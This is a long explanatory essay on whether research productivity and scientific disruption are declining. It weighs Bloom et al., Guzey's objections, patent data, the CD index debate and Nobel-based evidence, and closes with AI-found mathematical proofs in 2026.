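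Researchers also have more to learn over time, which economists call the *burden of knowledge*. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that the age at which inventors obtained their first patent had risen and that research teams had grown. We would expect both trends if each person needs longer to reach the frontier of knowledge and then knows a smaller part of it.

The burden probably explains only part of the decline. If inventors start a forty-year career five years late, they lose an eighth of their working time. If each project also needs three specialists instead of one, output per researcher falls to about 29% of its earlier level. That drop is large, but it is less than fourfold, well short of 18-fold or 41-fold. The burden is also an input limit, because people have limited time to learn. It would slow research even if the remaining discoveries were no harder than the old ones.

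Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Economists often represent this by raising research effort to a power below 1. With a power of 3/4, twice as many researchers produce 2^0.75, or about 1.7 times, as many ideas. For chips, this adjustment reduces the 18-fold increase in effort to about 9-fold, which halves the measured fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues point out that no plausible allowance for duplication removes the decline. They also expect less duplication when research expands gradually than when it doubles in one year.

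Finally, the institutions that do research may have become worse at it. Large, old companies can be slow to approve a good idea, and scientists may spend more of their time on grant applications. Such a decline would be reversible, because it would come from how people organise research and not from a shortage of things to discover.

All four explanations predict less progress per researcher, so the figures for effort and growth cannot show how much each one contributes.

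### Guzey's objections

The writer Alexey Guzey and four co-authors published the most detailed criticism of these results in 2021, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They object mainly to the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth, which means that a constant number of researchers with constant productivity would double transistor counts every two years forever. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster by the end of that period with only 18 times the research effort.

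Bloom and colleagues had conceded part of this point in their paper, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, also asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Percentages matter for living standards, because a gain of $1,000 a year means much less to a rich society than to a poor one. But they are a poor guide to how many discoveries remain, because the percentage growth each researcher produces can fall even when each makes as many discoveries as ever.

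Guzey and colleagues also found the definition inconsistent. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade. But they measured crop yields in percentages, though yields have also risen by roughly constant amounts. The criticism is fair but makes little difference to most of the crop results. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so using bushels instead of percentages changes the measured output by a factor of about two. For corn, the fall in productivity would shrink from 52-fold to perhaps 25-fold.

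Their criticism of total factor productivity is stronger. In the United States, this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. It also misses most of the value of free services. When people switched from buying the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to using Wikipedia, measured output fell even though readers had far more to read.

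Total factor productivity is clearly a poor measure of invention over a decade or in a single country, but the error would have to be enormous to overturn the result for the whole economy. Research effort rose 23-fold while measured growth fell by a factor of nearly two. If growth in the 1930s was measured correctly, constant research productivity would require true growth in the 2000s to be 41 times the measured figure. Measured productivity growth of 1% a year, for example, would have to mean true growth of 41% a year.

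For chips, Guzey and colleagues tried to show that a few plausible adjustments could remove the decline. They began with the narrower 8-fold increase in effort and halved it, assuming that semiconductor research now serves many purposes besides denser chips, such as solar cells and sensors. They then divided by four because the most talented people may have left for software, and by two because the firms had become older and slower. With these adjustments, improvements became twice as easy to find.

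The last two adjustments rest on guesses. Dividing spending by researchers' pay already allows for some loss of talent, although Guzey and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that pay tracks ability so closely. Slower firms would explain a fall in research productivity but wouldn't disprove it. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant. Their exercise gives good reason to doubt the exact figure of 18, but much less reason to doubt that the effort needed has risen.

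Bloom and his three co-authors replied in September 2021, and Guzey and colleagues printed the reply as an appendix. They argued that they study exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit, and that sustaining this growth appears to require research effort that also grows exponentially. They added that exponential growth is even harder to achieve where technology improves only by constant amounts despite a rapid rise in research. They defended the claim about growth but didn't answer the objection that their paper's title and the popular summaries were about ideas.

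### Patents per dollar of research

Researchers can avoid the problem of defining an idea by counting patents. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched US patents to confidential census records covering almost every private US business with employees from 1977 to 2021. This let them examine separately how research leads to patents and how patents relate to a firm's growth. Bloom and colleagues had inferred the number of ideas from growth, so they could not tell a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them.

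Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the mid-2010s. Fort and colleagues explain why earlier economists had found a decline: patents per dollar did fall among companies listed on the stock market, but those companies hold a shrinking share of US patents. Listed companies may not be typical of American firms, so the results that Bloom and colleagues obtained from them are also in some doubt.

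Fort and colleagues also looked at how an individual firm's patenting changed when its research spending changed. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its stock of research by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the mid-2010s, the same increase went with nearly 5% more. After allowing for research spending, however, the average number of patents per firm had declined, though this kind of decline was clear in only two of the 18 combinations of measures they tried.

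A rise in patents means little if the new ones are trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted *breakthrough patents*, using a method that Bryan Kelly and three other economists published in 2021. A computer compares the wording of each patent with that of patents from the five years before and the five years after. The patent's score is its similarity to the later patents divided by its similarity to the earlier ones, so it scores highly if it differs from what came before but resembles what followed. A routine patent that resembles both equally scores 1. Breakthroughs are the top 5% of all patents since 1836, after scores are adjusted for differences between years. According to Asterisk, they include patents for the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food.

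Breakthroughs per dollar of research rose steeply during the boom in personal computers and the Internet, then fell, but ended above their starting level. Asterisk, which drew on a 2025 version of the study, reported that firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per dollar as in 1977. The 2026 version supports a rise, but not a steady one. The series ends with patents from 2011 because the method needs several later years for comparison, so it does not cover recent AI.

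Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% in the late 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, while the share from firms in information industries such as software and telecommunications reached 37%. This supports the view that new fields take over as old ones mature, a shift that a study of only established products would mostly have missed.

Patents have serious weaknesses as a measure of ideas. Firms keep many inventions secret, and patents differ greatly in value. Changes in the law and in company strategy also affect the count, as they did with Huebner's patent figures. Comparing patents' texts helps in judging their quality, but a patent may score highly because it introduced vocabulary that later became fashionable. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could be getting harder to find.

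### How both results can be true

The two groups reach apparently contradictory results because they define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar, whereas Bloom and colleagues count percentage growth per researcher. Imagine an industry with 1,000 patents whose 100 researchers obtain 100 new ones a year. Later it has 10,000 patents and 300 researchers, who obtain 450 a year. Each researcher now produces 1.5 patents a year, up from 1, so by a count of new patents, ideas have become easier to find. But the stock of patents grows by only 4.5% a year, down from 10%. Growth per researcher has fallen almost sevenfold, so by Bloom and colleagues' measure, ideas have become much harder to find.

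The real decline, if there is one, is smaller than in this example. Fort and colleagues report that the total US stock of patents grew faster over the period. But research spending almost tripled, so the stock's growth rate would also have had to almost triple for research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, to stay constant.

Fort and colleagues' results on growth support the same conclusion. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. In the late 1970s, 10 percentage points of extra growth in a firm's patents was associated with 1.2 points of extra growth in sales per worker. By the mid-2010s, the figure was 3.7 points. In a related calculation for total sales, patents accounted for between 1 and 4 percentage points of patenting firms' growth in each five-year period, or about a quarter of their growth over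 four decades. That contribution showed no clear upward trend even though research spending almost tripled. Firms were therefore getting more patents for each dollar of research spending, but not clearly more growth.

The decline was in the growth that patents do not explain. After accounting for patents and changes in employment, size and age, Fort and colleagues found that something common to all patenting firms began to hold back growth in the 2000s. They suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Bloom and Jones commented on the paper, but neither appears to have published a reply.

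In an earlier version of the study, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) also estimated what patents were worth to investors from how a firm's share price moved when it received one. When a firm spent more on research, its number of patents rose by more than in the past, but their total market value rose by less. The ideas may have become less valuable, or firms may have found it harder to profit from them.

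### Whether markets reward better firms less

Asterisk favours the second possibility. A country's productivity is an average across firms, weighted by their share of the market, so it rises when firms improve and also when better firms take business from worse ones. Economists call the second effect an improvement in *allocative efficiency*. Suppose one firm produces 200 units per worker and another 100, and the better firm employs 70% of the workers. The average is 170. If both firms become 10% more productive but the better firm's share of workers falls to 60%, the average rises only to 176, a gain of 3.5%. The shift in workers cancels about two thirds of the improvement, even though neither firm had trouble finding ideas.

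Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Decker and colleagues, whose work Asterisk summarises, found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates concluded that the main problem is that firms behind the leaders no longer catch up as quickly. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests other causes, including slower workforce growth, which reduces the number of new firms, and large companies that use political connections to hold back competitors. The group is a think tank that employs one of Fort's co-authors, so its support for her conclusions is not independent.

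Competition may also make inventions lose their value sooner. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of research had doubled. They ask why companies would keep increasing their research budgets if research productivity were falling by 8–10% a year. They argue that research has become more productive, but rivals' products make its results obsolete more quickly. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, soon had more than 18 rivals and lost its lead to Lotus a few years after its launch.

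But research productivity can fall even while a company's returns on research rise. A 1% improvement is worth far more to a firm with sales of $50 billion than to one with $1 billion, so a growing firm can afford to pay more for the same percentage gain. Part of the return may also be profit taken from rivals, in which case the company gains more than the economy does.

A loss of market efficiency in recent decades cannot explain the earlier decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the economy fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but only 8-fold from the 1960s onwards and 1.7-fold from the 1980s. About a fivefold fall therefore came before the 1970s, when Fort's data begin. The loss of market efficiency could explain much of the smaller decline since the 1980s.

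### What would separate the two explanations

The most useful evidence would come from measures of technical performance that don't depend on sales, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Weak competition might reduce the incentive to improve chips, but it does not easily explain why each doubling took more research than the last. The chip case is therefore better evidence than economy-wide figures that improvements have become harder to find.

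Crop yields are more ambiguous evidence because they are measured on working farms. Asterisk points out that breeders could be producing better seed as easily as ever while farmers are slow to buy it. Yields from the best new varieties in test plots would help to settle the matter. If those yields keep pace with research effort while farm yields lag, the problem is slow adoption, but if they lag too, breeders are finding improvements harder to make.

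For the economy as a whole, economists could look for reforms that make it easier for productive firms to expand. If growth then rises without more research, markets were holding it back. A large increase in research effort, which AI may soon provide, would test the other explanation, that discovery itself is the difficulty. The Economic Innovation Group argues that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a boom, because new ideas would still meet the same obstacles to their spread. If so, chips, batteries and drugs should improve much faster while measured growth lags behind. If technical performance barely improves despite the extra research, the difficulty lies in discovery.

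## Citation records and scientists' judgements of discoveries

Most of science has no measure of progress comparable to the transistor count, so researchers use indirect evidence to judge whether discoveries are becoming rarer or less important. Some study which earlier papers scientists cite. Others ask scientists to compare famous discoveries, or look at how long Nobel Prize winners waited for their prizes.

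### How the CD index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the *CD index* (for consolidation and disruption) in 2017 to classify patents, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. It runs from −1 to +1 and depends on whether the later works that cite a paper also cite that paper's own sources. If they cite only the paper, it may have made its sources obsolete, and it counts as *disruptive*. If they cite the sources too, the paper has reinforced earlier work and counts as *consolidating*. The formula is

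CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and R is the number that cite at least one source but not the paper. Researchers usually count the works that appear within five years of the paper's publication.

Suppose ten later works cite a paper. Six cite the paper but not its sources, and four cite both. Another ten works cite only the sources. The score is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 10), or 0.1. The table shows how the score changes with other citation patterns.

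| Cite only the paper (F) | Cite both (B) | Cite only its sources (R) | CD index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 90 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

An important paper can have a low score. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper scores −0.22, because it used established theorems to build a method for calculating how electrons behave in matter. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes.

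### The reported decline

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. Their main sample was 25 million papers from Web of Science, a commercial database, and they checked the results against four other collections. The average score fell in every field. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage declines.

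| Field | Average at the start | Average in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 |
| Papers in physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 |
| Patents in computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 |
| Patents in drugs and medicine | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 |

Most of the fall came early, and the patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005. The common verbs in paper and patent titles changed over time from ones such as "produce" and "determine" to ones such as "improve" and "use". The share of distinct words in titles also fell, but this is weaker evidence, because common words recur more often as the number of titles grows.

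Although average disruptiveness fell, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. If a field publishes 100 such papers a year while its total output grows from 1,000 to 10,000, their share drops from 10% to 1%, but breakthroughs arrive as often as before. Park and colleagues concluded that science does not appear to have reached the end of its "endless frontier". A steady number of breakthroughs from a much larger research community would also fit Bloom and colleagues' finding that progress takes more and more effort.

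### Entries with no recorded references

The most serious challenge to these results concerns papers and patents that the databases list as having no references. If a paper has no listed references, no later work can be counted as citing them, so B and R are both zero. A single later citation then gives the paper a score of F / F, or +1, which is the maximum.

Such entries alone can create a decline. Suppose 30% of a database's early entries and 2% of its recent ones have no recorded references, and the rest average 0.02 in both periods. The overall average then falls from 0.31 to 0.04, even though nothing about the research has changed.

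Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that errors in the data drove the measured decline in disruptiveness. They found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly +1 in the original data. A fault in the plotting software had left these entries out of a chart of the score distribution, but they remained in the calculations. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost vanished and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They also checked the originals of 100 papers and 100 patents that scored +1 and were recorded as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

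The patent database has a related problem because it begins in 1976, so a 1980 patent that cites only patents from 1970 appears to cite nothing. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) corrected for missing citations and found that the number of highly disruptive patents had increased since 1980, particularly in information technology.

On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of Holst's critique, along with a reply from the original authors. In earlier versions of the two texts, the decline was smaller but still present after Holst and colleagues added a term to the original statistical model to allow for entries without references. For papers in SciSciNet, a free database, the fall between 1944 and 2011 shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. For patents, the fall between 1980 and 2010 shrank from 0.37 to 0.16.

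Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, ran the critics' model on their own data and found the same remaining decline of 0.16 for patents, and a decline of 0.08 for Web of Science papers between 1945 and 2010. Both sides therefore find that some decline remains after the correction. In the critics' figures, it is about a quarter of the original decline for papers and just over two fifths for patents. The patent figure may still be too high, because the extra term does not correct for patents that have lost only some of their references.

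Park and colleagues call the remaining decline large because it roughly equals the gap between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and an average Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131. But that gap is small on a scale from −1 to +1, and the comparison mainly shows how closely most scores cluster around zero. They also stress that the decline is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be in a sample of more than 20 million papers.

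They concede the plotting fault but say it affected only two panels of one figure. They also defend keeping works without references, since a pioneering invention may have nothing to cite. Their examples include early biotechnology patents, such as one on producing human growth hormone. That is a good reason not to delete every work without references, but it does not justify giving the maximum score to works whose references are merely missing from the database.

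Park and colleagues' best point concerns the critics' data. In SciSciNet 23% of works score +1, compared with 4% in Web of Science. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, one in five works in the critics' sample is not research, but something such as an obituary, a book review or a children's book. Park and colleagues also looked up the critics' 100 papers in Web of Science, which contained 48 of them. It had recorded the references correctly for 45, and the original study had excluded the other three. The check of 100 papers is therefore weak evidence of errors in the original sample. However, Holst's team had also found the same pattern in Web of Science data. In The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst maintains that his team successfully reconstructed the original analysis, while Funk says they did it improperly.

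In their 2024 title, the critics wrote that data errors "are the hidden drivers" of the decline, but they gave the *Nature* version a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. The milder title fits their own figures better. Even so, Vincent Ginis, who led the research, said in a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. He added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking, only that the earlier study is not a reliable basis for judging.

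### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, we could not be sure what the remaining decline means, because scientists now cite far more than they used to. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that this growth pushes disruption scores towards zero.

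A later work can cite a given paper only once, but a longer reference list gives it more chances to cite one of that paper's sources. R therefore grows faster than F and B. In the worked example, raising R from 10 to 70 lowers the score from 0.1 to 0.025, although the same ten works cite the paper in the same way.

Longer reference lists can also move later papers from F to B. Suppose each of a paper's sources has a 5% chance of appearing in a later work that cites the paper. The chance that at least one appears is 40% with 10 sources and 87% with 40. The paper with 40 sources will look much more consolidating, even if its ideas are just as new. Some researchers avoid the problem with R by counting only how many papers score above zero, but the shift from F to B lowers that count too.

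Petersen and colleagues tested their argument with a simulated citation network whose papers had no content. The number of papers grew by 3.3% a year and the length of reference lists by 1.8%, as in real science. The average score fell about as much as in the original study, and began to rise when they stopped the lists from growing. They also compared long online articles in the journal *PNAS*, which had 57 references on average, with its ordinary articles, which had 41. Scores for the long articles were slightly closer to zero, and the number of references explained the whole difference.

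They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for references, citations and team size. Disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, by 0.06 standard deviations, which they describe as no more than noise. This is better evidence of a flat trend than of a revival. The analysis can't confirm or rule out the steepest decline, which came before 1995.

Adjusting for the length of reference lists may also hide some real disruption. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes how adjusting and not adjusting can both mislead. If a paper has few references because it breaks with earlier work, its short list is part of what makes it disruptive, and the adjustment removes some of that effect. Without the adjustment, however, changes in citing habits look like changes in discovery. Citation data alone cannot show which error is larger.

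### Whether other evidence agrees

Those who argue that innovation is becoming less disruptive point to the number of studies that have found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report one. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors. Many of the studies apply the same index, or a closely related one, to the same few databases, so they may share its errors and are not 105 independent confirmations.

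The studies that use no citations are more useful. One examined the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. By another measure based on wording, however, the number of breakthrough patents per research dollar ended higher than it began. Other studies found declines among car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. The likeliest explanation for these declines is that a new product or style changes most when it is young, rather than that artists, for instance, were running out of possible pictures. Mobile phone makers' most disruptive products were also their earliest.

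The exceptions fit the same explanation, because they are often in young or fast-changing fields. Disruptiveness rose after 2010 in economics papers that use machine learning, after 2014 in AI research, and also in fetal surgery.

Critics also doubt that the index measures innovation. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three later citations can score 0.33, well above the Nobel average. They also reanalysed data from another study and found that the countries with the largest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq, at 57.5%, and Nigeria, at 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite local work instead of the international literature. The index can still identify some famous breakthroughs, such as the DNA paper, but an average over millions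 of ordinary papers may mostly reflect such citation habits.

Better versions of the disruption index may be possible. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) describes one by Huang and Xie, who compare a paper with each of its references separately and average the results. They found that their index identifies work that won Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards far more accurately than the standard index.

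### How scientists rank Nobel-winning discoveries

Asking scientists directly avoids the problems of citation records. In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the scientist Michael Nielsen published a survey in *The Atlantic* in which they showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of the Compton effect, which helped to establish that light behaves like particles and won the prize in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which made denser hard disks possible and won in 2007.

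In physics, 93 scientists judged 1,370 pairs of discoveries. Collison and Nielsen scored each decade by the chance that physicists would prefer one of its discoveries to one from another decade. Scores were highest for the 1910s to the 1930s and then declined, with a partial recovery in the 1960s. In chemistry and medicine, scores rose slightly in the second half of the 20th century.

Collison and Nielsen argued that science was getting much less for its money, because funding and the number of scientists had grown enormously while the best discoveries had become little or no better. This inference is reasonable, since a larger research community should produce more candidates for each prize and therefore better winners. But the survey doesn't measure how many discoveries just missed a prize. If the number of excellent discoveries tripled, the committees would still give one prize a year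 in each field, and the survey would miss most of the increase.

The judges may also favour older work because of their education. Physicists learn about the discoveries of the 1920s as students, and these have had a century to prove useful, while discoveries from the 1980s were little more than thirty years old when the survey took place. This bias probably explains some of the decline in physics, but it would also have lowered the scores for recent chemistry and medicine, which still rose slightly.

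The survey stopped at the end of the 1980s. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen explain that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won Nobel prizes, too few to rank, and they call this scarcity suggestive in itself. Their count looks too low. By then the physics prize alone had rewarded at least five, including the isolation of graphene in 2004 and the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Some of the apparent shortage also came from prizes that had not yet been awarded. CRISPR gene editing, described in 2012, won the chemistry prize in 2020, and the 2005 work behind mRNA vaccines won the medicine prize in 2023.

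### The lengthening wait for a prize

Nobel committees wait longer to reward discoveries than they once did. According to Clancy, about 90% of awards before the 1970s went to papers from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. Santo Fortunato and colleagues drew attention to the delay in a 2014 letter to *Nature*. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* quotes Fortunato's suggestion that science may be "running out of fundamental discoveries". Horgan saw the trend as support for his book *The End of Science*, but acknowledged in National Geographic (2014) that not all physicists agree.

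The delay between a discovery and its prize can grow because major discoveries have become rare, so committees must reach further back to find a worthy winner, or because discoveries have become more plentiful, so more of them are waiting for a prize. Suppose a field makes two prize-worthy discoveries a year and the committee rewards one a year, in the order they were made. After 40 years it has rewarded 40 discoveries, all from the first 20 years, so the latest winner has waited 20 years. The wait grows by six months every year.

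UnHerd says committees may also have become more cautious, waiting to see how significant a discovery turns out to be. In physics, experiments can also cause delay. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody could detect it until 2012, when CERN had a large enough accelerator, and the prize came a year later. That delay fits Rescher's account of science, in which discoveries remain available but need increasingly expensive instruments.

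### What these records can reveal about a limit

Citations and prizes reflect how scientists use and value existing knowledge. They can help answer questions about how science is organised, such as whether researchers rely on a narrower range of earlier work than they used to. Park and colleagues found that they do, and that papers and patents drawing on less varied sources tend to be less disruptive. If that relationship is causal, funders could partly reverse the decline in disruptiveness by encouraging wider reading or riskier projects.

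The records are much less informative about how much remains to be found. An average CD index of zero means only that works that cite a paper without its sources are about as common as works that cite both. The physical sciences reached an average of zero by 2010, and physicists detected the Higgs boson and gravitational waves within the next five years. A field could also make consolidating discoveries indefinitely, each building on earlier work, as Kohn and Sham's did.

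Park and colleagues argue that the similar declines across fields count against the idea that scientists have already made the easiest discoveries, since different fields would probably run out of them at different times. This is a fair objection to a simple version of that idea, but we would also expect similar declines if record-keeping improved and reference lists lengthened in every field at once.

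The data also do not support a date near 2030. The main series ends with papers from 2010, because the index needs five years of later citations, and the survey of Nobel discoveries ends two decades earlier. Most of the measured decline had happened long before then, so extending the trend would not produce a sudden halt. A field with ten discoveries left could have the same citation record as one with ten million left, because the records cover only published work.

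## What AI systems have discovered in 2025 and 2026

Recent research by AI systems offers a more direct test. Huebner suggested that the decline in his data might reflect the limits of the human brain rather than a shortage of things to find. If so, capable machines should make progress on problems where people had stalled, whereas if almost nothing important remained, even very capable machines would find little. Until recently nobody could run this test, because AI systems were poor researchers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that five years earlier these systems struggled with word problems for schoolchildren.

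Mathematics gives the clearest results, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Many of the recent proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core program, its *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few standard assumptions. People then have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question.

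### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% yielded results. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The solutions cover 90 of the 500 problems on an AI-generated list of the most important in mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

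The work was cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which each of many people gets one of a fixed set of colours. Each rule links two people, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one person, using the rules to colour the others, and starting again with another colour if they clash. The conjecture states that if the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, then with enough colours available, even finding one that obeys 1% of them is *NP-hard*, meaning at least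 as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

This matters because it implies that many practical problems are hard too. One is splitting a group in two to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a fast method that always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible split. It now follows that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless all those thousands of hard problems also have fast solutions.

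The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate. Proofs in this area depend on a code, a way of writing down a solution so that a few random checks reveal any errors. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards the conjecture for years, told him that the AI's proof uses a completely new code with a strange recursive construction. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish their own milestone on the problem.

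The same release included a proof that a computer with very little memory can answer the same yes-or-no questions with or without random choices, a statement known as L = BPL. For an input of a billion bits, such a computer has working memory for only some fixed multiple of 30 bits, enough to keep track of a few positions. It can check whether two points in a maze connect by wandering at random and remembering only its current position. In 2005 Omer Reingold proved that a computer can solve this maze problem without random choices and with hardly more memory. The new theorem extends his result to all the yes-or-no questions that such a computer can answer with random choices. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, though a community of researchers had been trying to prove it. He cites OpenAI's written paper for the proof and mentions no Lean version.

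### A conjecture about quantum computers

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Quantum computers can factor large numbers far faster than any known ordinary method because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern, and random data almost never has one.

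PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the argument. After a quantum computer has read the data T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the data, with a degree of at most 2T. An ordinary computer therefore only has to estimate that polynomial. Take this small example, in which every x is 0 or 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so an ordinary computer should read that bit first. Under the conjecture, if the value varies much at all, some bit has a noticeable influence on it. The computer keeps reading the most influential remaining bit until none matters much, and can then predict the answer for most inputs. The number of reads it needs grows only as a fixed power of T.

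PSI's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The proof extends earlier ideas from several mathematicians. Four experts at Stanford and MIT have since understood the proof and written an exposition of it. The same four had settled a special case themselves in August, so the field was still making progress without AI. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. The result is therefore better evidence that AI can find proofs quickly than that it can find proofs people could not.

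### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson explains it with a random model in which each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x). Up to a trillion, the model predicts about 38,000 more primes than the actual 37.6 billion. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to any number n never grows much faster than √n, which is one million when n is a trillion.

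People had stalled on this problem. Howlett reported in May 2026 that hardly anyone was still attempting it (*Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*). In August, Howlett wrote that Anthropic's model Claude could not solve it either, though it had made progress on a related problem (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*).

OpenAI's October release included a weaker version, with an error of roughly n^(7/8) in place of √n. When n is a trillion, that bound is about 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes below a trillion, but nobody had previously proved a bound of this kind with a power below 1. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined getting so far without proving the full hypothesis. They rate the proof as not very original because it mainly made two existing methods work together.

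On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the full hypothesis and a more general version. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The Lean community certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four checks at the University of Waterloo, including one with a second, independently written kernel, found no errors. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

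Alpöge gave Claude months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a comparison relayed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge chose to adapt a method that had worked for a simpler analogue of the problem, and Claude supplied much of the technical work in areas he had not mastered. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people could learn all of that in a career. The proof therefore suggests that the burden of knowledge, which economists blame for part of the fall in research productivity, had been holding this field back, and that a machine can handle more of that burden than a person can.

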